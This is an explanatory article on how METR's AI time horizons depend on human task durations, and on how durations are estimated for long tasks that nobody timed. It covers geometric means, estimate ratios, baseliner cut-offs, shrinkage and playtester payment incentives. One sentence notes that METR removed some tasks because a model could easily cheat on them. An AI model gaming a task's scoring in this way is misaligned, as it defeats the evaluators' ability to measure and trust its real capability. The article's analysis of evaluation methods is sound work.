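# Estimated human durations for AI benchmark tasks that nobody has been timed on

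## Task durations in AI time horizons: how they are measured, estimated and compared

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). They tested models released since 2019 on 170 software and research tasks and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3.

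The hours in a time horizon are the hours a task takes people, and they indicate how hard the task is. An AI that completes a two-hour task usually needs far less than two hours. Every horizon therefore depends on knowing how long people take, which takes a lot of work to measure. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, but some tasks still had no usable timing, so someone estimated their durations by judgement. Timings are missing most often for long tasks, and METR (2026) acknowledges that most of the longer ones have no timed attempt. Those tasks also matter most for the newest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability report of November 2026, has an appendix on difficulty estimation and human timing.

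### From task lengths to a time horizon

A horizon study starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score. METR's tasks range from picking out the shell script in a list of four file names (3 seconds) through converting data from one format to another (56 minutes) to speeding up a financial backtesting program with custom graphics-card code (8 hours). The researchers assign each task a human working time, called its task length. An AI model attempts every task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

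METR then fits a curve to the results. The probability that a given model succeeds at a given task is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where

- p is the predicted probability of success,
- t is the task length,
- h is the model's 50% time horizon,
- β is a positive number for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer,
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

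The researchers know t in advance. For each model, they look for the h and β that make its observed passes and failures most likely. They give less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so that a family of twenty similar puzzles does not outweigh the rest.

When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. For other task lengths, the formula is easier to use in terms of odds: p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1 has odds of success of 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), as METR set out in a methods note of March 2026. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

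Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon without a logistic curve. For each AI, they consider the average success rate on tasks of human time t, assume that this rate falls as t grows, and define the horizon as the t at which it crosses 50%. They fit a more flexible curve than METR's, but they still measure the horizon in human time.

The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together from the same answers. If a question is harder than its author thought, this shows up in its estimated difficulty. METR's version instead fixes each task's difficulty beforehand as the logarithm of its human time. This gives the result a unit that anyone can understand, but it also means that the fit cannot correct a wrong task length. *Robustness check of METR's time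 horizon trend*, a blog post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), criticizes METR's analysis for treating every human time as precisely known, whether it comes from timing several people or from a guess.

The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if the estimated task lengths in a suite were all double their true values, every horizon would also be doubled and the curves would fit equally well.

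### How timed attempts become a task length

A baseline is a timed human attempt at a task under set conditions. The people METR pays to make these attempts, called baseliners, are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. For most tasks longer than a minute, they work in the same computing environment and from the same instructions as the AI, while METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task.

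METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. Successes at one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours, whereas the arithmetic mean would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits these data because human completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. A few people take much longer than the rest, and their times have a large effect on an arithmetic mean. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted AI success better.

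Two parts of the suite depart from this procedure. For tasks of a few seconds, METR staff answered questions in a purpose-built web app that stopped the clock when they responded, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. For RE-Bench, a group of machine-learning research problems, METR gave baseliners eight hours to get the best score they could. It then assigned every task a length of eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark.

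Counting only successful attempts is the most debatable step. Kwa and colleagues defend it partly because estimating how the chance of success grows with time spent would take many more attempts per task. They also argue that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Some lacked the right expertise, some apparently got bored, and the payment scheme gave people reason to guess quickly or to give up and move on to a more promising task. But counting only successes biases the estimated task lengths downward, because the people who succeed are disproportionately fast. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

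### What replaces a missing baseline

Some tasks have no successful human attempt to time, because METR asked nobody to try them, no baseliner chose them, or everyone who tried failed. For these tasks, a researcher estimates how long a human would take, sometimes after consulting an expert. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, 29% of tasks have durations estimated this way.

Kwa and colleagues say they based their estimates on the length of similar tasks that had successful baselines and on the length of quality-assurance runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions. METR's web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mentions both expert estimates and times from such runs. Quality-assurance runs are not done under the strict conditions of a baseline. The tester may be a colleague of the task's author, or may stop to fix the task halfway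 through. Someone still has to judge from the run how long an outside contractor who sees the task for the first time would take. An estimated duration is thus any task length that rests on such a judgement instead of on the times of successful baselines, however much evidence went into it.

### What an estimate has to settle

"This task takes three hours" is not yet a claim that anyone could check. Three hours for whom?

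How long a task takes can depend more on knowledge of the project than on anything else. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's code repositories and compared the people who maintained the code with outside baseliners. On the issues that both groups attempted, the baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long. A small error in a plotting script took the maintainer 5 minutes and the baseliner 81. Adding simple comments to ten Python files took under 5 minutes for someone who knew the files and 93 for someone who did not. The exact multiples are unreliable because there were only a handful of issues, but the gap is large enough to matter for estimates. An estimate of 5 minutes for the plotting error would have been right for the maintainer and sixteen times too low for the baseliner. The AI models' results were in line with the baseliners' times and not the maintainers', which is a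 reason to prefer baseliners' times for measuring AI time horizons. METR accordingly advises reading its two-hour tasks as tasks that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

Task durations also depend on the person's skill and tools. METR notes that top engineers, such as the staff of AI laboratories, would be faster than its baseliners. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the time-horizon method to a different set of machine-learning tasks, and its reference person is a median AI researcher working without AI help. METR's RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, so the same number of hours represents different amounts of work in the two datasets.

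An estimate also has to refer to either the median time or the mean time. When times are lognormal, the slow tail pulls the arithmetic mean above the median by a factor of e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the log times. With s = 0.7, about two thirds of people finish within a factor of two of the median, and the mean is 28% higher than the median. In METR's data, switching from geometric to arithmetic means would raise task lengths by about 25%. Estimators who are asked how long a task would take "on average" may give the larger figure without realizing it.

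METR estimates a task's duration from successful attempts only. If six people attempt a task, and two succeed in three hours while the other four give up after eight, METR's rule makes the task three hours long. If we instead treat each failure as evidence that the task takes that person more than eight hours, the median time is above eight hours. Both estimates are defensible. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data with failed attempts included, and the time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

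Whether METR's task lengths are too high or too low depends on the standard they are compared with. METR says on its web page that they probably overestimate how long an expert takes, meaning an expert in the middle of their regular job who already knows the background. Kwa and colleagues expect the lengths of long tasks to be underestimates, because the calculation leaves out the hours of baseliners who failed. Comparing an estimated duration with a measured time is therefore informative only if both refer to the same kind of person working under the same rules.

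### Estimate ratio, bias and noise

Where a task has both an estimated duration and a measured time, the simplest comparison is to divide the one by the other:

estimate ratio = estimated duration / measured time

A ratio of 2 means that the estimate was twice as long as it should have been, and a ratio of 1/2 means that it was half as long. A logarithmic scale treats these as errors of equal size in opposite directions, because log 2 and log 1/2 are equally far from zero. It also fits the horizon formula, which uses task length as log t.

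Estimates of task duration can be biased, noisy or both. Bias is a systematic tendency to be too high or too low, and the geometric mean of the ratios of estimated to actual duration expresses it as a single factor. Noise is the scatter of those ratios around that typical value, and can be expressed as the standard deviation of their logarithms. If every estimate is exactly twice the actual duration, the estimates are biased but not noisy, and dividing by two corrects them all. No such correction is available for errors that run in both directions with no pattern.

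Researchers often summarise the bias and spread of estimates in one phrase. METR, for example, reports that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true task length, so one in five is outside that range. For a task that really takes one hour, the range runs from 15 minutes to 4 hours. If the ratios of estimated to true length are lognormal and centred on 1, the standard deviation of their natural logarithm is ln 4/1.28, or about 1.08, because the middle 80% of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations to either side. Slightly under half of the estimates would then be within a factor of two, and about one in thirty would be off by more than a factor of ten. The phrase does not show the bias, because estimates that were all three times too long would also fit it.

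Measured times are imperfect too. If a task's time is based on only one or two baseliners, part of the scatter in the ratios comes from how fast those particular people were, not from errors in the estimates.

### Relative errors and overruns

Much of the research on predicted durations predates AI time horizons and uses percentages, which can give a very different impression of the same data than ratios do. If three tasks each took one hour and were estimated at two hours, half an hour and four hours, the ratios of estimated to actual time are 2, 1/2 and 4. The cube root of their product is about 1.6, so the typical estimate was about 60% too long.

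A common alternative is the mean absolute relative error, which is the absolute difference between the estimate and the measured time, divided by the measured time and averaged over the tasks. Here the three errors are 100%, 50% and 300%, and the mean is 150%. This measure mixes bias with noise, and the one large overestimate accounts for two thirds of the total. An underestimate can also never be wrong by more than 100%, while an overestimate has no limit, so someone who guessed one minute for all three tasks would get a mean error of 98% and appear to be the better estimator.

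Studies of software projects tend to report overruns, meaning the extra time as a share of the *estimate*. A job with an estimate of 100 hours that takes 130 has an overrun of 30%. To get the estimate ratio, write the overrun as a fraction and calculate 1/(1 + overrun). An overrun of 30% is a ratio of 1/1.3, or 0.77. A job that finishes early has a negative overrun, and the same rule works. For a task with a measured time of one hour:

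| Estimate | Estimate ratio | Relative error | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 | −75% | +300% |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | −50% | +100% |
| 46 minutes | 0.77 | −23% | +30% |
| 2 hours | 2 | +100% | −50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | +300% | −75% |

The conversion is exact for a single job and practically exact for the median of a group of jobs, but it can mislead when applied to a mean. Suppose one project takes twice its estimate and another takes half. The overruns are +100% and −50%, so the mean overrun is 25%, which converts to a ratio of 0.8 and makes the estimators look optimistic. The actual ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their geometric mean is 1. Averaging overruns gives the most weight to the projects that ran latest, so a ratio calculated from a published mean overrun will make people look more optimistic than they were, and the distortion grows with the variation between projects.

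## How much METR's task suites rely on estimated durations

In METR's time-horizon paper, published in March 2025, about one task length in eight was an estimate. Kwa and colleagues had timed people on 148 of 169 tasks and used researchers' estimates for the other 21. Elsewhere they give the size of the suite as 170. The tasks came from three collections. HCAST, the largest, supplied 97 software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied its seven machine-learning research problems. The other 66, called Software Atomic Actions, take 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote them because models released before 2023 failed at everything longer.

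All 21 tasks with estimated durations were in HCAST, where they made up 22% of the tasks. Their share of the whole suite was lower, at 12%, partly because METR had timings for all the very short tasks.

### How the share grew

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 HCAST tasks that were not in the paper but had since passed METR's quality checks. It also removed 15 tasks, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. Using METR's public data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66, have durations estimated by an expert rather than measured. That is three times as many as before. The number of tasks with measured times rose only from 148 to about 162, so most of the growth came from tasks with estimated durations.

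| | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the suite | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks with estimated durations | 21 (12%) | about 66 (29%) |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with a human baseline | 6 | 5 |
| Of these, without one | 8 (57%) | 26 (84%) |

Long tasks account for much of the change. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but the number with baselines fell by one.

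Some shorter tasks have estimated durations too. If METR sorts tasks the same way as Nguyen and Fithian, 26 of the roughly 66 estimates are for tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 40 are among the 197 shorter tasks, or about 20% of them. Without the Software Atomic Actions, that share is close to 30%, so even a task of an hour or two has a fair chance of having an estimated duration.

METR added long tasks because it had too few to measure the best models with any precision. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the horizon on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one. But METR calculates these intervals by resampling task families, tasks and runs without changing the length assigned to each task. If the duration estimates for the added tasks were all too high by the same factor, the interval would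 be just as narrow.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, discussed how this affects newer models in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six tries. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because there were so few very long tasks and their lengths were more often "guesstimated". By Cotra's count, only five of the 19 had measured baselines. Results on short tasks do little to show whether such a model's horizon is 12 hours or 30, because it passes nearly all of them either way. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page of current figures that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

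In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements to harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new tasks have much longer estimated durations than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Newsroom America also says that humans had completed the tasks in the suite and that METR scored difficulty by how long they took. This was already wrong for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, whose durations were estimated.

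### Why the long tasks lack timings

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), one of the METR paper's authors said that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining. If that money paid for the 2,529 hours of attempts in the paper, an hour cost about $60. At that rate, four attempts would cost $80 for a 20-minute task and $4,800 for a 20-hour task.

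Many of those attempts fail and so produce no usable time. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the Software Atomic Actions, but in only 286 of 558 at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. At a success rate of one in two, METR needs eight attempts to get four usable times, so the 20-hour task would cost about $9,600 if the people who fail work as long as those who succeed. The METR author told abstractapplic that the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. The author wished METR had baselines for every task, but expected METR to adopt a different framework for arguing that models are safe before that happened.

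Besides having a financial reason to drop tasks that were going badly, most baseliners had to stop after about eight hours, according to abstractapplic's slightly simplified account of the rules. Few people can finish a 20-hour task under such a limit.

A cut-off also distorts the times of people who do finish, as abstractapplic showed with two imaginary tasks. The first takes people between 1 and 10 hours and the second between 1 and 100 hours, with every time in the range equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, 78% of attempts at the first task succeed, but only 7% of attempts at the second. After four attempts at each, the first task will almost certainly have a measured time. There is a three-in-four chance that the second will not, in which case someone has to estimate its duration.

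If one of the four people does finish the 100-hour task, its measured time is far too short. Everyone who succeeds at either task takes between one and eight hours, so both tasks get a length of about four hours. Without the cut-off, the geometric means would be about 5 hours and 39 hours. A rough guess by someone who had read the instructions could easily be closer to 39 hours than the four-hour baseline is. More baselines under the same rules would therefore reduce the number of estimates but not necessarily make the lengths of long tasks more accurate.

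### Who makes the estimates, and from what

The researchers and experts who estimate METR's task lengths can draw on similar tasks, quality-assurance runs and failed attempts. They have much more of this evidence for some tasks than for others.

Estimating a task's length by comparison requires similar tasks with known lengths. HCAST has plenty of these for a half-hour task. For a 20-hour task, a researcher had at most six baselined tasks of eight hours or more to compare it with in 2025, and five in 2026, when 26 others had to be estimated. Those few tasks cover different kinds of work, and their measured times may be too short because of the cut-off. Comparison is therefore least reliable for long tasks, which most often depend on it.

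A quality-assurance run provides an actual time, but usually for only one person. If the logarithms of people's times have a standard deviation of 0.7, one person's time is off by more than a factor of two about a third of the time. The geometric mean of four people's times would be off by that much only about one time in twenty.

Failed attempts also provide some evidence. If several competent people have worked on a task for eight hours without finishing it, it probably takes longer than that, but their attempts don't set an upper limit. Some tasks have no successful human attempts, and Barry, who wrote METR's March 2026 methods note, describes estimates of this kind as generally quite noisy.

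METR sometimes changes a task's length after publishing it. In the January 2026 update, it revised the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept from the old suite. It also changed the definitions of 13 of those tasks, which could explain their new times, but the other 13 kept their definitions. Some of the 26 times may have been measured rather than estimated, because METR uses the phrase "human time estimate" for all its task lengths.

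### RE-Bench's fixed eight hours

METR set the length of the seven RE-Bench tasks at eight hours, without measuring or estimating it, because the tasks have no finishing point: people working on them try to get the best score they can. The pass mark is the average score of people who had worked for about that long.

Counting RE-Bench tasks as eight hours long treats slow or unsuccessful people differently from the rest of the suite. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the people reached the pass mark, so eight hours is roughly the median time needed to reach it. For HCAST, METR would have excluded the half who fell short. If it did the same for RE-Bench and timed how long the others took to reach the mark, the task lengths would be below eight hours, because some of those people must have reached it early.

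Under this convention, a harder problem gets a lower pass mark instead of a longer duration, so almost any error will be in the pass mark rather than the number of hours. If the few people who tried a problem were unusually good, an AI has to do better than a typical eight-hour worker to pass, and its horizon is underestimated.

RE-Bench also makes it unclear how many long tasks METR has timed. Kwa and colleagues placed all 21 of their estimates in HCAST, so they must have counted the RE-Bench tasks as baselined. Yet METR later reported only six baselined tasks of eight hours or more in the same suite, and RE-Bench alone has seven tasks, so at least one of them must have been left out of that count. Cotra's figures suggest that all seven were. Cotra found five baselined tasks among the 19 *longer* than eight hours, and METR found five among the 31 of eight hours *or more*. If both are right,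 none of the 12 tasks at exactly eight hours, which include the RE-Bench tasks, counts as baselined. But Cotra may have reused METR's figure of five for a slightly different set of tasks. If some of the five are RE-Bench tasks, METR has timed people to completion on fewer than five tasks of eight hours or more.

### How one task got its length

The task that abstractapplic describes in detail is one they wrote for HCAST in April 2024. No baseliner ever completed it, so METR knew it was probably long, but its main evidence for how long was the hours reported by a playtester, someone who works through a new task to try it out. METR required abstractapplic to recruit and manage the playtester, and paid both of them more if the reported hours were higher.

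METR needed long tasks, which may be why it paid more for them. But the reported hours both determined the payment and served as evidence of the task's length, so someone who wanted more money could either write a longer task or report more hours for the same one. The playtester also answered to the task's author, whereas a baseliner would be a stranger whom METR had picked. abstractapplic reports having been completely honest and trusts the playtester, but remains uneasy about the temptation for other contractors.

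METR's dataset gives 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version.

We can calculate the minimum error without knowing the true times. The estimate for the easy version is 1.8 times the estimate for the hard one. Suppose the hard version actually takes a given kind of person at least as long as the easy one. If the hard estimate is correct, the easy one is at least 80% too long. If the easy estimate is correct, the hard one is at least 44% too short. If both are equally wrong, each is off by a factor of at least 1.34, the square root of 1.8, so in every case at least one estimate is off by that much.

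That error is small for these estimates. Barry recalls hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and baseliners' times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the average time. But anyone who knows the two versions can see this mistake without timing anybody. A researcher who compared the two numbers should have caught it, so METR evidently did not check every estimate against the figure for the most similar task.

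This can happen even if everyone reported their hours accurately. If the same playtester did the easy version first, they may have spent much of that time understanding the problem and then finished the hard version quickly. Two playtesters who work at different speeds could also produce such figures. In either case, the hours would be wrong as estimates of how long a newcomer needs for each version.

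Without a successful baseline, nobody can tell whether the estimates for this task are too high or too low overall. One contributor's experience is also not enough to establish how many of METR's estimates depend on playtesters' reports, or how often anyone inflated the hours. METR may also have adjusted the reported numbers. When abstractapplic reanalysed the 2025 data without the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed. One of abstractapplic's proposed explanations was that METR had been very good at removing bias from its estimates.

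The payment terms are still a reason to suspect that the estimates are too high, whereas the eight-hour limit biases the measured times downward. abstractapplic pointed out that, because the estimated tasks tend to be harder, the two biases together would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks. In 2025, abstractapplic thought this mattered little for models with horizons under an hour, but worried about what would happen if someone used HCAST to evaluate much stronger models without another round of baselining. METR used Time Horizon 1.1 to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when 26 of the suite's 31 longest tasks had no baseline.

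## METR's comparison of estimates with measured times

In its March 2026 methods note, METR compared some of its estimated durations with the times of people who completed the same tasks. The note is mainly about how much time horizons depend on choices in the analysis. METR made the comparison because it needed to know how noisy its task lengths were before it could try to correct for the noise.

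METR first measured how much baseliners' times vary on the same task. It assumed that a successful attempt takes the task's true length multiplied by a lognormal random factor, with the same spread for every task. It estimated the true length as the geometric mean of the successful times. Only tasks with at least two successes can contribute, because variation can't be measured from a single time. The standard deviation of the log of the factor was 0.78. METR found that the model fitted reasonably well, with no clear sign that the spread differed between tasks.

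ErnestScribbler's reanalysis points to a similar spread. In it, an error in the task lengths as large as the spread between people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Horizons scale directly with task lengths, so the spread itself must be a factor of about 2.3, or a standard deviation of 0.83 on the log scale.

METR then examined the tasks that had both an estimate and successful baselines. The estimates were made first, so the estimators could not have adjusted them to fit the measured times. METR treated the baseliners' times as the true durations and fitted the same kind of random factor to the estimates, this time with a standard deviation of 1.05. This fit gives a factor of 3.8 for 80% of estimates, which METR rounds to 4. The factor for single attempts is 2.7, which METR rounds to 3.

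If the errors are lognormal and unbiased, we can calculate how often each kind of evidence comes close to the true length. Taking the geometric mean of four attempts halves the standard deviation.

| Evidence for a task's length | Standard deviation of log error | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate | 1.05 | 49% | 81% |
| One timed attempt | 0.78 | 63% | 92% |
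| One attempt and an estimate, combined | 0.63 | 73% | 97% |
| Four timed attempts | 0.39 | 92% | over 99% |

### What an estimate is worth

The geometric mean of n attempts has an error variance of 0.78²/n, and an estimate has one of 1.05². The two are equal when

n = 0.78² / 1.05² ≈ 0.55

so an unbiased estimate carries about as much information as half a timed attempt.

An expert's estimate is still useful when a task has only one successful baseline. Suppose an expert estimates six hours and the one baseliner who succeeds takes two. METR normally drops the estimate once it has a baseline, so it would count this as a two-hour task. The most accurate way to combine the two times is to weight the log of each by the inverse of its variance. The baseline then gets 64% of the weight and the estimate 36%, and the task length is about three hours. With four successful baselines, the estimate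 would get only 12% of the weight, so METR would lose little accuracy by ignoring it.

Asking more experts helps less than it would if their estimates were independent. Experts who read the same instructions and compare the task with the same few timed tasks will tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging does not remove shared errors. If the estimates were independent, about seven would in theory be as good as four timed attempts.

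An estimate was worth about half a timed attempt, which is less than one might expect given the information some estimators had. Kwa and colleagues made sure that a human had completed every task in the original suite at least once, though many of these completions did not count as baselines. Someone who knows how long such a completion took should estimate about as well as someone who has seen one timed attempt. Either the estimators in the comparison had no such completion to go on, or a colleague's time is a poor guide to a contractor's. METR does not describe what those estimates were based on.

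### How firm the figures are

METR does not report how many tasks it compared. With 10 tasks, a measured standard deviation of 1.05 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.7 and 1.8. The range containing 80% of the estimates could then be anything from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 10. With 30 tasks, it would be between a factor of 3 and a factor of 6.

METR's public data do not fill this gap. As Barry explained, they give each task one length, labelled as coming from either baselines or an estimate. With only one length per task, readers cannot pair an old estimate with the times that replaced it. The comparison also predates the harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026, so the figure of 1.05 does not measure how good the estimates for those tasks are.

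Because METR treated the baselines as the truth, part of the 1.05 may also be the baseliners' own scatter. METR may have subtracted it, but its description of the method doesn't settle this. If it did not, the estimates are better than they look:

| Successful baselines per compared task | Noise left in the estimates | One estimate is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.2 attempts |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.8 attempts |
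| 4 | 0.98 | 0.6 attempts |

Barry recalled that 60% of estimates were within a factor of three, which is weak evidence that METR did subtract the baseliners' noise. That figure corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.3 for the raw ratios. Estimates with a noise of 1.05, each compared with a single baseliner with a noise of 0.78, would produce almost exactly that, because √(1.05² + 0.78²) = 1.31. But the figure was second-hand and may have been for a different set of tasks.

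The missing average matters more. METR gives no typical estimate ratio, and when it simulates errors in the estimates it assumes that they are centred on the true length. If 1.05 measures the total distance between estimates and measured times, it contains any bias as well as the noise:

1.05² = bias² + noise²

where the bias is the logarithm of the typical estimate ratio. Suppose the typical estimate is twice the true length. The bias is then ln 2, or 0.69, and the noise is only 0.79. Anyone who knew this could halve every estimate, and each corrected estimate would be worth a whole timed attempt instead of half of one. The same sum works if the typical estimate is half the true length, in which case the correction is to double it.

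A single average might not be the right correction for long tasks anyway. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An estimator who considers only the work itself might put a ten-minute task at five minutes, an estimate ratio of 0.5. Leaving the same five minutes out of a four-hour task would hardly change the ratio. If METR's comparison contains many short tasks, underestimates of this kind could cancel out overestimates of longer ones, and the average would look accurate.

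### Why a 20-hour estimate probably means a shorter task

METR concludes from the amount of noise in the time estimates that those for most of the longest tasks in its suite are probably too high. This can be true even if the estimators have no tendency to guess high.

A task estimated at 20 hours may really take 20 hours. It may also take 6 hours and 40 minutes, if the estimate was three times the true length, or 60 hours, if the estimate was a third of it. An unbiased estimator is as likely to triple a task's length as to cut it to a third. But far more tasks take around seven hours than around 60, so most of the wrong 20-hour estimates belong to shorter tasks.

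To put a number on this, we have to assume how true task lengths are distributed. Let them be lognormal, with a median m and a log standard deviation s, and let the estimates have a noise of v. For an estimate E, the median of the possible true lengths is

m × (E/m)^w, with w = s² / (s² + v²)

The exponent w is between 0 and 1, so it pulls the estimate towards the typical task, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. With a median of one hour, s = 1.5 and METR's v = 1.05, w is 2.25/3.35, or 0.67. An estimate of 20 hours then implies a true length of about 7.5 hours, with an 80% chance that it is between 2.5 and 22.5 hours and about a one-in-eight chance that it is 20 hours or more.

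Estimates for very short tasks shift upward, so a 3-minute estimate implies about 8 minutes. Baseline times also need some shrinkage, but much less. If four unhurried baseliners averaged 20 hours on a task, its implied length would be 16.5 hours.

The result depends heavily on the distribution that we assume. The table gives the true length implied by a 20-hour estimate:

| Log standard deviation of true lengths | Median task 1 hour | Median task 4 hours | Median task 8 hours |
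|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.2 hours | 8.6 hours | 12.4 hours |
| 1.5 | 7.5 hours | 11.8 hours | 14.8 hours |
| 2.0 | 10.5 hours | 14.1 hours | 16.4 hours |

If task lengths have a median of one hour and a standard deviation of 1.5, 95% of tasks take between 3 minutes and 19 hours. This describes HCAST reasonably well, whose tasks METR lists at one minute to 30 hours. The standard deviation of METR's listed lengths would be too high to use directly, though, because errors in the estimates spread them out. If all the listed lengths were estimates and the true lengths had a standard deviation of 1.5, the listed lengths would have a standard deviation of about 1.8.

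The median is harder to choose because the tasks that need estimates tend to be longer than the rest of HCAST. A median of four or eight hours may be more realistic for them than one hour. The 20-hour estimate shrinks to 12 hours with a four-hour median and 15 hours with an eight-hour median, compared with 7.5 hours with a one-hour median.

An unknown bias has an even larger effect. Suppose, in the first case (a median of one hour and s = 1.5), that METR's figure of 1.05 combines a twofold bias with noise of 0.79. An estimate of 20 hours then implies an actual time of about 6 hours if estimates are typically twice the actual time, or about 18 hours if they are typically half of it.

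The estimators may also have done some of the shrinking themselves. The formula assumes that an estimate is the true length plus an error unrelated to how common tasks of that length are. But a careful expert whose first impression is 30 hours, and who knows that hardly any HCAST task takes that long, might write down 15. That estimate already allows for the scarcity of long tasks, so shrinking it again would make it too short.

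METR could check for this by sorting the compared tasks by their *estimates*. If the tasks with the longest estimates took people much less time than estimated, the estimates need shrinking. If the times matched, the experts had already shrunk them. METR has not published the comparison in that form, and the results for long tasks would be hard to interpret because they depend on who finishes them.

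### Tasks that nobody finished

METR can compare an estimate with a measured time only if somebody finished the task. METR (2026) had baselines for five of its 31 longest tasks, so the comparison can include very few long tasks, where estimates matter most.

METR paid people to work for up to eight hours, but they began to drop out well below that. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI models. They think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low, but the comparison of estimates with measured times leaves out every task that no baseliner completed successfully, whatever the reason people gave up.

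The eight-hour limit also distorts the remaining data. Suppose a task's true length is 20 hours and people's times vary as METR found, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Each baseliner then has a 12% chance of finishing within eight hours. If four people try, there is a 60% chance that none of them succeeds and the task is left out of the comparison. Anyone who succeeds will typically have taken about 5.4 hours.

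A prior estimate of 20 hours for this task would be correct, but the comparison would show it as 3.7 times too long. An estimate of five hours, a quarter of the true length, would appear almost exactly right. The comparison thus exaggerates overestimates of long tasks and conceals underestimates. If METR did publish an average estimate ratio above 1, some of the excess could come from the limit rather than the estimators' errors.

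Because of the limit, an estimate would tend to be closer than the baselines to the true length of the 20-hour task, however many baseliners succeeded. The limit alone gives the baselines an error of 1.3 on the log scale, compared with 1.05 for a typical unbiased estimate. For an eight-hour task, the baselines would still be better, because their average would be a little over half the true length, an error of about 0.6. This all assumes that experts estimate 20-hour tasks as accurately as the shorter ones in METR's comparison, which nobody has shown.

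Failed attempts reduce the shrinkage. In the earlier example, the 20-hour estimate implied a true length of 7.5 hours. If one baseliner has worked on that task for the full eight hours without finishing, the implied length rises to about 12.5 hours. If four have, it rises to about 20. These figures assume that everyone who failed was making progress and only ran out of time. A failure by someone who left after an hour, or who lacked the expertise to finish, is much weaker evidence that the task is long.

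METR's argument that the longest tasks are probably overestimated is therefore most convincing for tasks that it never gave to baseliners. If several competent people worked on a task all day without finishing it, an estimate of 20 hours may well be about right. METR's public label doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of task.

Whether the failures should change the estimate also depends on when someone made it. If the researcher knew that four people had failed, the 20-hour estimate may already account for the failures, and counting them again would make it too high. The estimates in METR's comparison came before the successful baselines, so they may have rested on less evidence than some of the estimates now in the suite. The estimates METR uses could therefore be more accurate than the ones it tested, but they are also for harder tasks, which could make them less accurate.

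Some tasks fall between the two groups because they have too few successes for their measured times to count. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR uses an expert's value for these tasks too. A task that one person in five finished has a measured time, however unreliable, and is more like the tasks nobody finished than a task everyone finished is. METR could learn something about its estimates for the hardest tasks by separately reporting the estimate ratios for tasks with few successes.

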